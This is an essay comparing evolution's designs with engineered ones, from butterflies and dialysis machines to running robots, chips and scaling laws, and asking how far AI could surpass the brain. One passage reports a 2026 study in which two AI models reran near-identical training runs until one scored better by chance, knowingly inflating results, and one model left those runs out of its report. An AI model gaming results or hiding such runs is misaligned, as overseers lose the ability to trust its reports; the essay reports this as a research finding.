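A monarch butterfly flies at least 47 million times as far as a 747 on the same energy, mainly because it weighs 0.6 grams and the airliner weighs hundreds of tonnes. But the 747 uses less energy to move each kilogram the same distance. The monarch's figures are very rough. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) pieced them together from a few papers whose information it describes as confusing.

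The Zephyr scores so well because the scores leave out energy that a flyer collects from sunlight or wind along the way. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) reported that evolution led on both measures, before AI Impacts added the Zephyr in 2022. By the mechanics above, mass times distance per unit of energy in steady flight equals *η* × (*L*/*D*) / *g*, where *η* is now the fraction of the fuel's energy that pushes the craft forward. Without that uncounted energy, a score of 112 would require a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 1,100, and the best gliders reach about 70.

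The same check reduces the albatross's lead. A score of 2.2, the middle of its range, requires *η* × *L*/*D* to be about 22. That is close to the bird's lift-to-drag ratio, so its muscles would have to be almost perfectly efficient. But muscle converts only about a quarter of its energy into work, which would give a score of about 0.6, the same as the 747's. The rest of the albatross's score presumably comes from the wind. Soaring is a real skill that airliners lack, but the albatross's engine and body do not seem much more efficient than a modern airliner's.

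### Artificial organs, solar panels and chips

When Open Philanthropy forecast AI progress in 2020, it compared a wider set of evolved and designed systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that, partly because of this comparison, Open Philanthropy assumed AI would need ten times as much computation as the brain. In the comparison, an informal eight-page document, the author judged that a human artifact typically needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as its biological counterpart for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. The author had expected the gap to be larger and less regular.

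The document has a summary table and rough calculations behind it, and the two do not always agree:

| Artifact and counterpart | Measure | Summary | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, kidney | Energy to run | 1,000 times worse | About 340 times worse |
| Artificial heart, heart | Energy to run | 10–100 times worse | Less than 20 times worse |
| Solar panel, plant | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better | "A little bit" better |
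| Solar panel, water plant | Time to repay the energy cost of making it | 10,000 times worse | 8,000 times worse |
| Plant making liquefied gas, liver making fat | Time to repay the energy cost of making it | 100 times worse | About 1,700 times worse |
| Nvidia V100 chip (2017), brain | FLOP/s per watt | 10–100 times worse | 300 times worse, adjusted to about 30 |
| Nvidia V100 chip, brain | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse | 600,000 times worse, adjusted to about 100,000 |
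| Camera sensor, eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000–10,000 times worse | 10,000–100,000 times worse, adjusted to 1,000–10,000 |
| Moving machine, animal | Energy to run | 100 times worse | None |

The dialysis machine shows how the author calculated these ratios. A machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient uses it for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week, so it averages about 170 watts per patient. The body uses about 80 watts, and the kidneys make up about 0.5% of its mass, so the author guesses that they use about half a watt. Dividing 170 by 0.5 gives a ratio of 340.

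The weakest step is assuming that a gram of kidney uses no more energy than an average gram of body. Kidneys are unusually active and account for roughly 7 to 10% of a resting body's energy use, or 6 to 8 watts, which would lower the ratio to between 20 and 30. But ordinary dialysis does only about a tenth of the filtering that healthy kidneys do, and it makes none of their hormones. Adjusting for the filtering brings the ratio back to a few hundred. The original answer may be about right, but only because two large errors cancel.

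Manufacturing is harder to compare. A $15,000 dialysis machine can serve 15 patients, or $1,000 per patient. The author converts this into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives 20,000 kWh. A kidney weighs about 150 grams, and at 1.5 kilocalories per gram it contains about 0.26 kWh. Each patient's share of the machine thus appears to take almost 80,000 times as much energy to make as a kidney. The author reduces this to about 10,000 times because patents and an inefficient industry inflate the machine's price.

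This method counts wages, patents and profits in the machine's cost but only food in the body's. The author accepts that it could overstate evolution's advantage by about a factor of ten, and solar panels are some evidence that it does. At $1 per watt, a panel costs as much as the electricity it generates in 20,000 hours of strong sunlight, or 11 years at five hours a day. Some water plants double their mass in half a day, so by this method panels appear about 8,000 times worse. But studies that measure the energy used to make panels usually find that the panels generate that much in about a year, which makes them about 700 times worse.

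Other rows depend even more on judgment. For the camera, the author multiplies its shortfalls in power, speed and precision, which assumes that a designer could trade each freely for the others. The author then reduces the result because the eye sees sharply only at the center of its view. The liver estimate starts from what the author calls a wild guess about how much of the organ is available to make fat. Given such uncertainties, most rows could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. That is as wide as the whole range from 100 to 1,000, so the gap may be much less regular than it looks.

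A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) defended using such comparisons in forecasting, arguing that the alternatives are worse, but called the support for a constant gap across fields "very small and fragile". The commenter also suggested why the gap might be roughly constant. If evolution and engineers both search enormous spaces of possible designs and neither gets close to the best one, their relative success might depend mostly on how much each has searched, whatever the field.

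The commenter also suggested repeating the comparison for earlier dates, which we can do for chips using the document's figures. Its author estimates that chips became about 1,000 times as energy-efficient between 2000 and 2017. A chip that was 30 times less efficient than the brain in 2017 therefore had a predecessor in 2000 that was about 30,000 times less efficient. For chips, at least, the gap depends heavily on the year we measure it.

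### Organs that nobody tries to build

The table also has a selection problem, as its author points out. A substitute that needs 100 times as much energy as the original organ is often useless as a medical device, so nobody invests in building it and there is nothing to compare. For many of the liver's functions, researchers do not even know exactly what a substitute would have to do.

Suppose that the true gaps are spread evenly from one to eight orders of magnitude, and that nobody builds anything more than four orders of magnitude worse than the original. A survey of existing artifacts would find gaps of one to four orders of magnitude, with an average of 2.5, when the true average is 4.5. The gaps would look small and consistent because of what people choose to build, and we would learn little from the survey about how well engineers do in general.

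This bias matters less if we only want to know about artifacts that people find worth building. An artificial heart that needs ten times the power of a real one can still keep someone alive. But we cannot use the survey to predict whether a machine will be worth building, which was the point in dispute for AI.

A larger sample of such comparisons would help. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists about 30 problems that both evolution and engineers have worked on, such as jumping, pumping blood and detecting sound. The project was meant to measure how long engineers take to go from half of evolution's performance to double it, and how efficient their solutions are when they first match evolution's performance. The page describes the project as still in progress and reports no results.

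### Better parts and worse runners

Running shows that good components are sometimes not enough. *Why animals can outrun robots*, a 2024 review in *Science Robotics*, compared five subsystems in animals and robots: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. According to its abstract, reproduced in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*, engineering technologies "meet or exceed the performance of their biological counterparts" with few exceptions. Animals still ran better, which the review attributed to how well their parts work together.

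Some individual comparisons strongly favor machines. Good lithium-ion batteries can deliver 10 kilowatts per kilogram, about ten times as much as animal tissue, according to CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* (2024). But improving one of a robot's abilities often worsens another, such as turning. HAMR-Jr, a robot small enough to fit on a penny, runs quickly forward and backward but moves poorly sideways and on bumpy ground. Cockroaches can run over gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks.

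Samuel Burden, the review's lead author, describes some exceptions in *Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024). Per unit of weight, an animal's metabolism gives about ten times the range of gasoline and almost a hundred times the range of batteries, though he notes that this advantage disappears where there are gas stations or electrical outlets along the way. Animals also have far more sensors spread through their bodies, but he doubts that sensors are the main obstacle. Even with perfect information about a robot and its surroundings, engineers would not know how to use it to make the robot run well.

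Burden also describes a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons while it develops, yet can still fly, find hosts and infect them as an adult. This complicates any comparison based on brain size, because a tiny brain can apparently control some very demanding behavior if it has the right body.

The review's evidence for the overall gap is less precise than its evidence about parts. The team had planned to score individual robots and animals but settled for a coarse ranking because, Burden explains, nobody has adequate measures of agility or robustness, and the team did not want to embarrass colleagues by scoring their robots. The gap is easier to measure in walking. Robots such as Honda's Asimo have motors at least three to five times as efficient as mammalian muscle, according to *Minimally Actuated Walking*, but can use well over ten times as much energy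 as people to walk. If the motors use nearly all of that energy, they must be doing at least 30 times as much mechanical work as human muscles for the same weight and distance. Most of that work is wasted, which is a fault in the design of the whole machine.

Running robots have improved a great deal since the review *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* gave the top speed of Atlas, one of the best humanoids of its time, as 2.5 meters per second, slower than an average jogger. At a half-marathon in Beijing in 2025, the fastest robot took 2 hours 40 minutes. The winner in 2026 took 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). It benefited from a liquid-cooling system for its joint motors, which its maker had adapted from smartphones.

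In August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. It then slammed into a padded wall and threw sparks from its waist (Rojas, 2026, *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds*). Chen (2026) wrote in *Humanoid robots have beaten Usain Bolt's 100-meter dash record* that the robots looked "absolutely ridiculous". Their designers had made them fast on a flat track without solving most of the other problems a running animal faces.

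Four-legged robots still lag behind animals of their size, and the fastest of them set its record mainly through better design. Engineers usually make a robot's legs as light as possible so they are easier to control. In *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead looked for ways to use the legs' weight. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam exchange energy through it, and a robot's legs can do the same through its body. In their model of a robot running at 10 meters per second, reversing the thigh's swing takes about 2.5 times the hip motor's maximum torque, or turning force. The motion of the other limbs supplies much of the difference.

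They used this analysis to design BP2, a 36-kilogram robot that reached 10.74 meters per second (about 39 kilometers per hour) outdoors, 22% faster than the previous record. The paper cites a formula summarizing the top speeds of 171 mammal species, which gives about 60 kilometers per hour for an animal of the same mass. Tao and colleagues note that robot motors already surpass muscle in torque and power for their weight. These robots were still slower than animals, even though they had already passed them on the variable that Kokotajlo considers decisive for flight.

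### Is intelligence like flight or like running?

Kokotajlo offers a useful test for arguments that AI must first acquire some property of the brain. Such an argument works only if the property is necessary and engineers are unlikely to find it soon after they have enough of the basic resources. Airplanes flew without flapping wings or a bird's energy efficiency, so neither was necessary. Flight control was necessary, but inventors found it quickly. Kokotajlo applies the same test to how much data a machine needs to learn.

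The coordination of a running body does better on this test, because robots needed it and engineers did not achieve it soon after they had powerful motors. Kokotajlo wrote that if flight were typical of such contests, this would be strong evidence that AI would arrive soon. Running suggests that flight is not entirely typical, but the gains of 2025 and 2026 show that a long delay can end quickly, at least for a narrow goal such as speed on a track.

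Intelligence resembles flight when customers want a result that a machine can deliver without an animal's other abilities. An airliner can't perch on a branch, catch a fish, find its own fuel or reproduce, but passengers only want it to take them to another city. People also built runways and fuel depots to suit aircraft. Similarly, someone who wants a mathematical proof doesn't need a machine that can also cook, and a business can reorganize its work around what a machine does well.

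AI developers may even have an easier task than aircraft designers did. The Wrights needed an engine with a good ratio of power to weight because it had to leave the ground. A data center stays on the ground, so the weight of its chips matters much less.

Intelligence could also be more like running in some ways. Some work is valuable only if a machine combines many abilities reliably, and failure in one spoils the rest. A machine with only some of those abilities is like an artificial liver that performs half of the organ's functions, which is of little use to a patient who needs them all. Burden adds that engineers are good at improving whatever they can measure. Speed is easy to measure, but agility is hard to measure, and judgment may be just as hard.

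Aircraft are also specialized. Airliners, helicopters and small drones each do some things that birds cannot, but no single machine has a dragonfly's range of abilities. The history of flight is therefore stronger evidence that machines will surpass people at particular tasks than that one machine will surpass them at everything. Kokotajlo would reply that AI does not have to match every human ability to transform the world, since sufficiently powerful research tools could do it.

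The analogy with flight also depends on knowing which resource matters. Engineers can use the mechanics of lift and drag to calculate how much power an aircraft design needs, but physics provides no comparable formula for intelligence. Kokotajlo proposes network size and training length as the key variables, but he acknowledges that his essay does not explain why they should be.

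## What can engineers do that evolution could not?

Brains evolved under limits that need not apply to a machine, just as aircraft use fuel and runways that birds never had. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offer a way to decide which of those limits matter. They ask why we have not already evolved any proposed improvement to the human body. They had drugs and genetic changes in mind, but we can ask the same question about a machine meant to surpass the brain. If there is a good answer, evolution's failure to make the change is no evidence against making it. If there isn't, we should suspect that the change has a drawback we have overlooked.

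Engineers can often do what evolution could not because circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and a newborn's brain uses 60%, so scarce food limited its size. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal, which could not widen much in an animal that walks upright. Plentiful food and Caesarean sections have relaxed both limits for people, and neither limit ever applied to computers. However, brain size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's cognitive ability (the correlation is about 0.33).

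We may also want traits that evolution did not favor. Organisms evolve to leave descendants, and a gift for mathematics might not help with that. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that enhancing such a trait probably has some effect that lowers fitness, and that we should identify this effect first. A person better at mathematics might, for example, lose interest in food or company. A computer's owner, however, may want it to do mathematics and nothing else.

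Evolution could not make other improvements. Cells build with proteins in water, using weak chemical forces, so no animal has evolved a titanium skeleton or a silicon chip. Evolution can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse. We might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller one becomes inflamed more easily, so the organ can't gradually shrink away. Evolution is slow, too. Bostrom and Sandberg estimate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population.

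Nerve signals are slow partly because of the brain's materials and partly because of a compromise that suited an animal with a small skull and little food. Animals could not grow metal wires, but they could have used more of the thick, fast nerve fibers, which take up more room and use more energy. The fastest fibers carry signals at about 120 meters per second, and many fibers in the brain carry them at only a few meters per second. Light in an optical fiber travels at about 200 million meters per second. At 10 meters per second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimeter brain. In that time, light in an optical fiber could cross a machine 3,000 kilometers wide, so a computer could be as large as a factory without having to think slowly.

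A person's learning also has to fit into one lifetime. Children inherit a genome of about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits. If the brain's synapses store 10¹⁵ bits, the genome is more than 150,000 times too small to pass that information on, even if cells could write it there. Bostrom and Sandberg caution that showing evolution lacked a method is not enough if it could have achieved the same effect another way. Evolution partly did so here, since people evolved language and can teach one another. But teaching is slow and incomplete, and parents cannot give their children copies of their trained brains.

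These explanations remove a reason to think that the brain is the best possible thinking machine, but they don't show that engineers can build a better one. Bostrom and Sandberg's argument works best for small changes to a body that already works. As they point out, fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is much easier than designing a car. AI developers did not start with a working brain that they could modify. Even small changes are risky. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeats the warning that attempts to enhance complex, poorly understood evolved systems often fail or backfire.

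### Advantages that need no better efficiency

Suppose a computer program thought exactly as well as a person and used just as much energy for each thought. It would still have several advantages, which Sotala (2012) surveys in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. (An upload is a hypothetical human mind that someone has moved onto a computer.)

The most obvious advantage is copying. A child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive. Sotala cites estimates that raising one in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over the first 18 years. Copying a program costs almost nothing if there is hardware to run it. A network with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second data-center link can send in under three minutes. An employer could also save a copy of an uploaded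 worker in a rested state and return to that version whenever the running one got tired.

Developers can also edit a program directly. They could make thousands of copies of a digital mind, change each in a different way, test them and delete the ones that got worse. Nobody can do that with people. Sotala notes that this advantage depends on how easy minds are to understand and modify. Developers of today's neural networks can read and change every weight, but they rarely know in advance what changing one will do, so they make most changes by further training.

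More hardware can give a digital mind more memory or more speed. Over a year, a mind that thinks 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month. But hardware mostly improves by doing more things at once, which doesn't speed up every task. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* processors, the job gets faster by a factor of

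1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a job can be divided among processors, 1,000 processors finish it only 9.9 times faster than one would, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. The extra processors may still help solve a larger problem in the same time.

### Hinton's two kinds of computation

Digital computers represent numbers as exact bits, so engineers can copy a program to any of them and get the same results. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called such programs "immortal" because they can outlive their hardware, but explained that this exactness uses a lot of energy. Multiplying two *n*-bit numbers digitally takes roughly *n*² operations on single bits. An analog circuit can do it by applying a voltage across a component and letting current flow, because the current equals the voltage times the component's conductance.

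No two analog circuits are quite alike. A network trained on one adapts to its quirks, so the resulting weights are of little use on another. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware, as it does in brains. What the network has learned can be passed on only by training another network to imitate its outputs, much as a pupil learns to imitate a teacher's answers.

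Digital copies of a network can share learning much more directly than people can. When developers train a large network, they give different data to many identical copies, average the adjustments the copies calculate, and apply the result to every copy. Each copy thus learns from the data given to the others. With a trillion weights at 16 bits each, a single exchange can involve 16 trillion bits, while a spoken sentence conveys perhaps a hundred. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, since most bits in the exchange carry little new information. In most current systems, this sharing also stops when training does. If one copy discovers something while working for a customer, the others don't learn it unless developers train the model again.

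Hinton has argued in his lectures that digital computation is better if energy is cheap. If it isn't, mortal hardware may be better, and he suggested in his 2022 paper that it may be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts. As with the two letter-sorting machines, which is better depends on the price of electricity, and by Cannell's cost estimates that price is already low enough for digital machines to do skilled work.

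### Do fast circuits give fast thought?

The transistors in a GPU switch more than a billion times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only hundreds of times. Cannell disputes that this difference would let a machine with a brain's abilities think millions of times faster than a person. He argues that fetching a large network's weights from memory takes time as well as energy.

An H100 chip reads from its main memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes. If a brain-sized network fills the memory of more than 1,500 such chips, it can take only about 42 steps per second, however fast the transistors are, because each step requires reading all of that memory. During each step, the chips have time to do the arithmetic for many copies of the network, so the spare computing power can run more copies but can't speed up any of them.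 Cannell expects that a million GPUs would likewise run about a million copies at roughly the speed of a brain.

Engineers can trade some of those copies for speed. If they spread one network over ten times as many chips, each chip has a tenth as many weights to read and finishes sooner. This stops helping when the chips spend most of their time sending results to one another. Engineers can also keep the weights next to the processors, as the chipmaker Cerebras does. OpenAI said in 2026 that its GPT-5.6 model would run on Cerebras hardware at 750 tokens per second, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-5.6*. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so this is more than 500 words per second, about 200 times as fast as people speak. OpenAI has not published the model's size. If it has far fewer weights than the brain has synapses, Cannell could still be right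 about brain-sized networks, but a machine evidently does not need to be that large to do skilled work quickly.

A machine might also use methods that a brain can't. People can recognize a face in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred neural steps in a row. A method that needed thousands of consecutive steps would be too slow for a brain, even if it took much less work overall. A computer could run it on a small, fast processor attached to a larger one that does many things at once. Cannell objects that such methods save arithmetic but move more data over longer distances, which takes energy. Nobody knows how much of human thought could be done with such shortcuts, but AI agents already use some. To sort a million numbers, for example, an agent can write and run a short program instead of working through the list itself.

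Running many copies of an AI can often substitute for running one copy faster. Cannell writes that 1,000 copies learning in parallel could gather a human lifetime of experience in about a month. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from adding copies. A thousand copies can search an archive very quickly, but they can't much shorten a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

### Can a method that reaches human level go further?

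A machine could have all these advantages and still be no more intelligent than its designers, but in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines would go on to surpass them. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that is far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion."

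Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns this into an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise has an exception for anything that stops people or machines from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision not to continue.

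Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people reach AI. Chalmers argues that AI+ will follow if the method is extendible, which means that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because "better sex" would not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain in detail, may not be extendible either, because once a simulation is accurate, making it more accurate will not make it more intelligent. People could still run the simulation faster, run many copies or experiment with changes to it, and Chalmers expects that this would help them find an extendible method.

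He thinks machine learning is probably an extendible method, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. Improving the algorithm improves the design, but extending the process may only add scale. An extendible method could therefore take a machine past human level without making it better designed than a brain.

Some kinds of machine learning may be harder to extend than others. A network that learns only to imitate one person would be no more intelligent than that person, even if it imitated them perfectly. Training on problems with checkable answers doesn't have this limit, because a program can pass its tests and run faster than any a person has written. Such training helps most where answers are easy to check.

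The step from AI+ to AI++ needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is *δ* times as capable as the one before, capability grows by a factor of *δ*ⁿ after *n* generations. With gains of 10% per generation, machines would be 100 times as capable after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

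Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle arising from the nature of intelligence itself. He answers that even small differences in ability can have large effects, and suggests that Alan Turing differed from an average person by enough to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. He also sees no reason to think evolution happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. He thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to prevent an intelligence explosion, because people or machines may decide not to build more capable successors.

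### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) finds the example of Turing much too weak. It is a single case from early computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show whether returns will hold up over many generations of machines. It also depends on equating intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

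He also has broader reasons for doubt. Research usually gets harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending far more on research, which became 18 times less productive. A single bottleneck could also hold back the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. Machines that design machines would still have to wait for mines, factories and power stations. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings.

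The chess example is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure skill. In the Elo rating system, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers anticipated this problem. He noted that an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost always fail on some rescaled version of it, so we have to choose measures that fit the ordinary meaning of intelligence. Thorstad makes a similar demand of his opponents. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

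Defenders of an intelligence explosion can better answer the claim that ideas get harder to find by pointing out that each improvement in AI also adds to the effort available for finding the next one. Suppose that doubling the ability of AI doubles the research it can do, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes only nine months, the third less than seven, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If each doubling needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the first ten take more than a century. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with either acceleration or slowdown. To predict which will happen, we would need to know how quickly research gets harder and whether AI can do all of it, including experiments that need scarce chips. Thorstad says diminishing returns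 place a burden of proof on anyone who predicts an explosion, but he does not treat them as decisive.

He is also disputing a much more ambitious claim than that AI can surpass the brain: that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that they may come close to human intelligence, and that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A machine could outperform every person without going much further than that.

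### Testing AI as a researcher

People can take the step from AI to AI+ themselves. Good's argument is about what happens when machines take over the design work, and in 2026 two groups tested whether AI agents could do some of that work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research organization Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, tried to invent a new training method. Each model could use 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments but had no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method neither model had seen, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

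SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behavior more likely. In programming tasks, the model often learns only whether each attempt passed or failed. SDPO also shows the model the error message, has it reconsider the attempt, and then trains it to answer from the start as it would after seeing the message.

On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over an existing method, apparently by copying ideas it already knew. But its method made training much slower. At similar training times, and without gains from outside the task's scope, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeated runs out of its report, and Fable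 5 mentioned them only in passing.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably encountered SDPO in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original, so having the idea was not enough. The test was demanding because SDPO is a successful method that its inventors chose to publish. We can't tell how many human researchers would have come close unless they are given the same task and budget. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

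Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent broader questions, the central ones from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, with $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

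The agents did well at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments, almost entirely without help. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents were much worse at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. They tested the most ambitious ideas on small datasets, got weak results and abandoned them within ten hours. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It finished with almost two-thirds of its budget for using the model unspent. Automated reviewers provided by the researchers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding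 caveats to their claims when they should have changed the research.

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. The agents gave up their more impressive claims when the data did not support them. In both studies, however, the agents had difficulty producing a valuable new result.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software for running the agent, they saw nearly all the same failures. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to one badly configured agent, though they may not apply to later models.

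Agents do better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including making a small language model train faster. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which people compete to train such a model to a fixed standard in the least time. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, AI systems helped with four recent improvements, but people produced some of the deepest improvements. One of those, a method called Muon, cut the training time by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

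Agents with these strengths can speed up AI research even if people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. Suppose engineering takes 80% of the time on a typical project, and agents could do all of it instantly. By Amdahl's law, researchers could then finish projects five times as fast. To go faster, they would need machines that were also better at the remaining 20%.

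## Has AI improved by growing larger or by being better designed?

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions per second, and IBM estimated that Kasparov could examine about three. The two played almost equally well, which means Kasparov lost despite being tens of millions of times better designed, measured per position examined.

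Deep Blue also needed a good program. IBM's engineers designed special chess chips that scored each position on about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Later programs needed far less searching. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10 while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

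To find out how much of this came from better programs, we have to hold the hardware fixed. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke worked out how well Stockfish, a leading free chess program, would play on old computers. He concluded that Stockfish running on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer would have matched Deep Blue. He estimated that better programs had cut the computation needed by a factor of about 100, equivalent to ten years of progress in hardware.

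The gains continued with Stockfish 12, released later in 2020, which used a small neural network to judge positions. Its developers reported that on equal hardware, it won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous version. In each pair, both programs play White once from the same opening. The test doesn't count the computation used to train the network.

Positions per second can also be a misleading measure of computation. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat an earlier version of Stockfish, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing 6, while examining 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. But AlphaZero ran a large neural network on every position, using chips made for that purpose, so its advantage per FLOP was far less than a thousandfold, and it may not have had one at all.

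### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then slowed, and simpler methods overtook these programs as computers got cheaper. Sutton's first example was chess, and he saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

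Sutton's essay is about which designs to choose, though people sometimes cite it as if it showed that design doesn't matter. He recommends search and learning because they keep improving as computation increases, which many other methods don't. He gives no reason to think that enlarging an arbitrary program will make it intelligent, and he doesn't address how much computation a good method should need.

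The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. For example, the networks that had transformed image recognition relied on a structure that people had designed so that the network would recognize an object wherever it appeared in the picture. Brooks is right, and Deep Blue's 8,000 features make it an awkward example for Sutton too. Stockfish's later history supports Sutton better. In 2023, its developers removed the last of their handwritten rules for judging positions because its neural network judged them better on the same hardware. The general method was also more efficient in this case, not counting the training.

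### How size and method affect loss

Researchers can measure how much extra computation improves a language model's performance. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the network gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

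In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that describe how quickly the rest of the loss falls. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit and estimated *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP.

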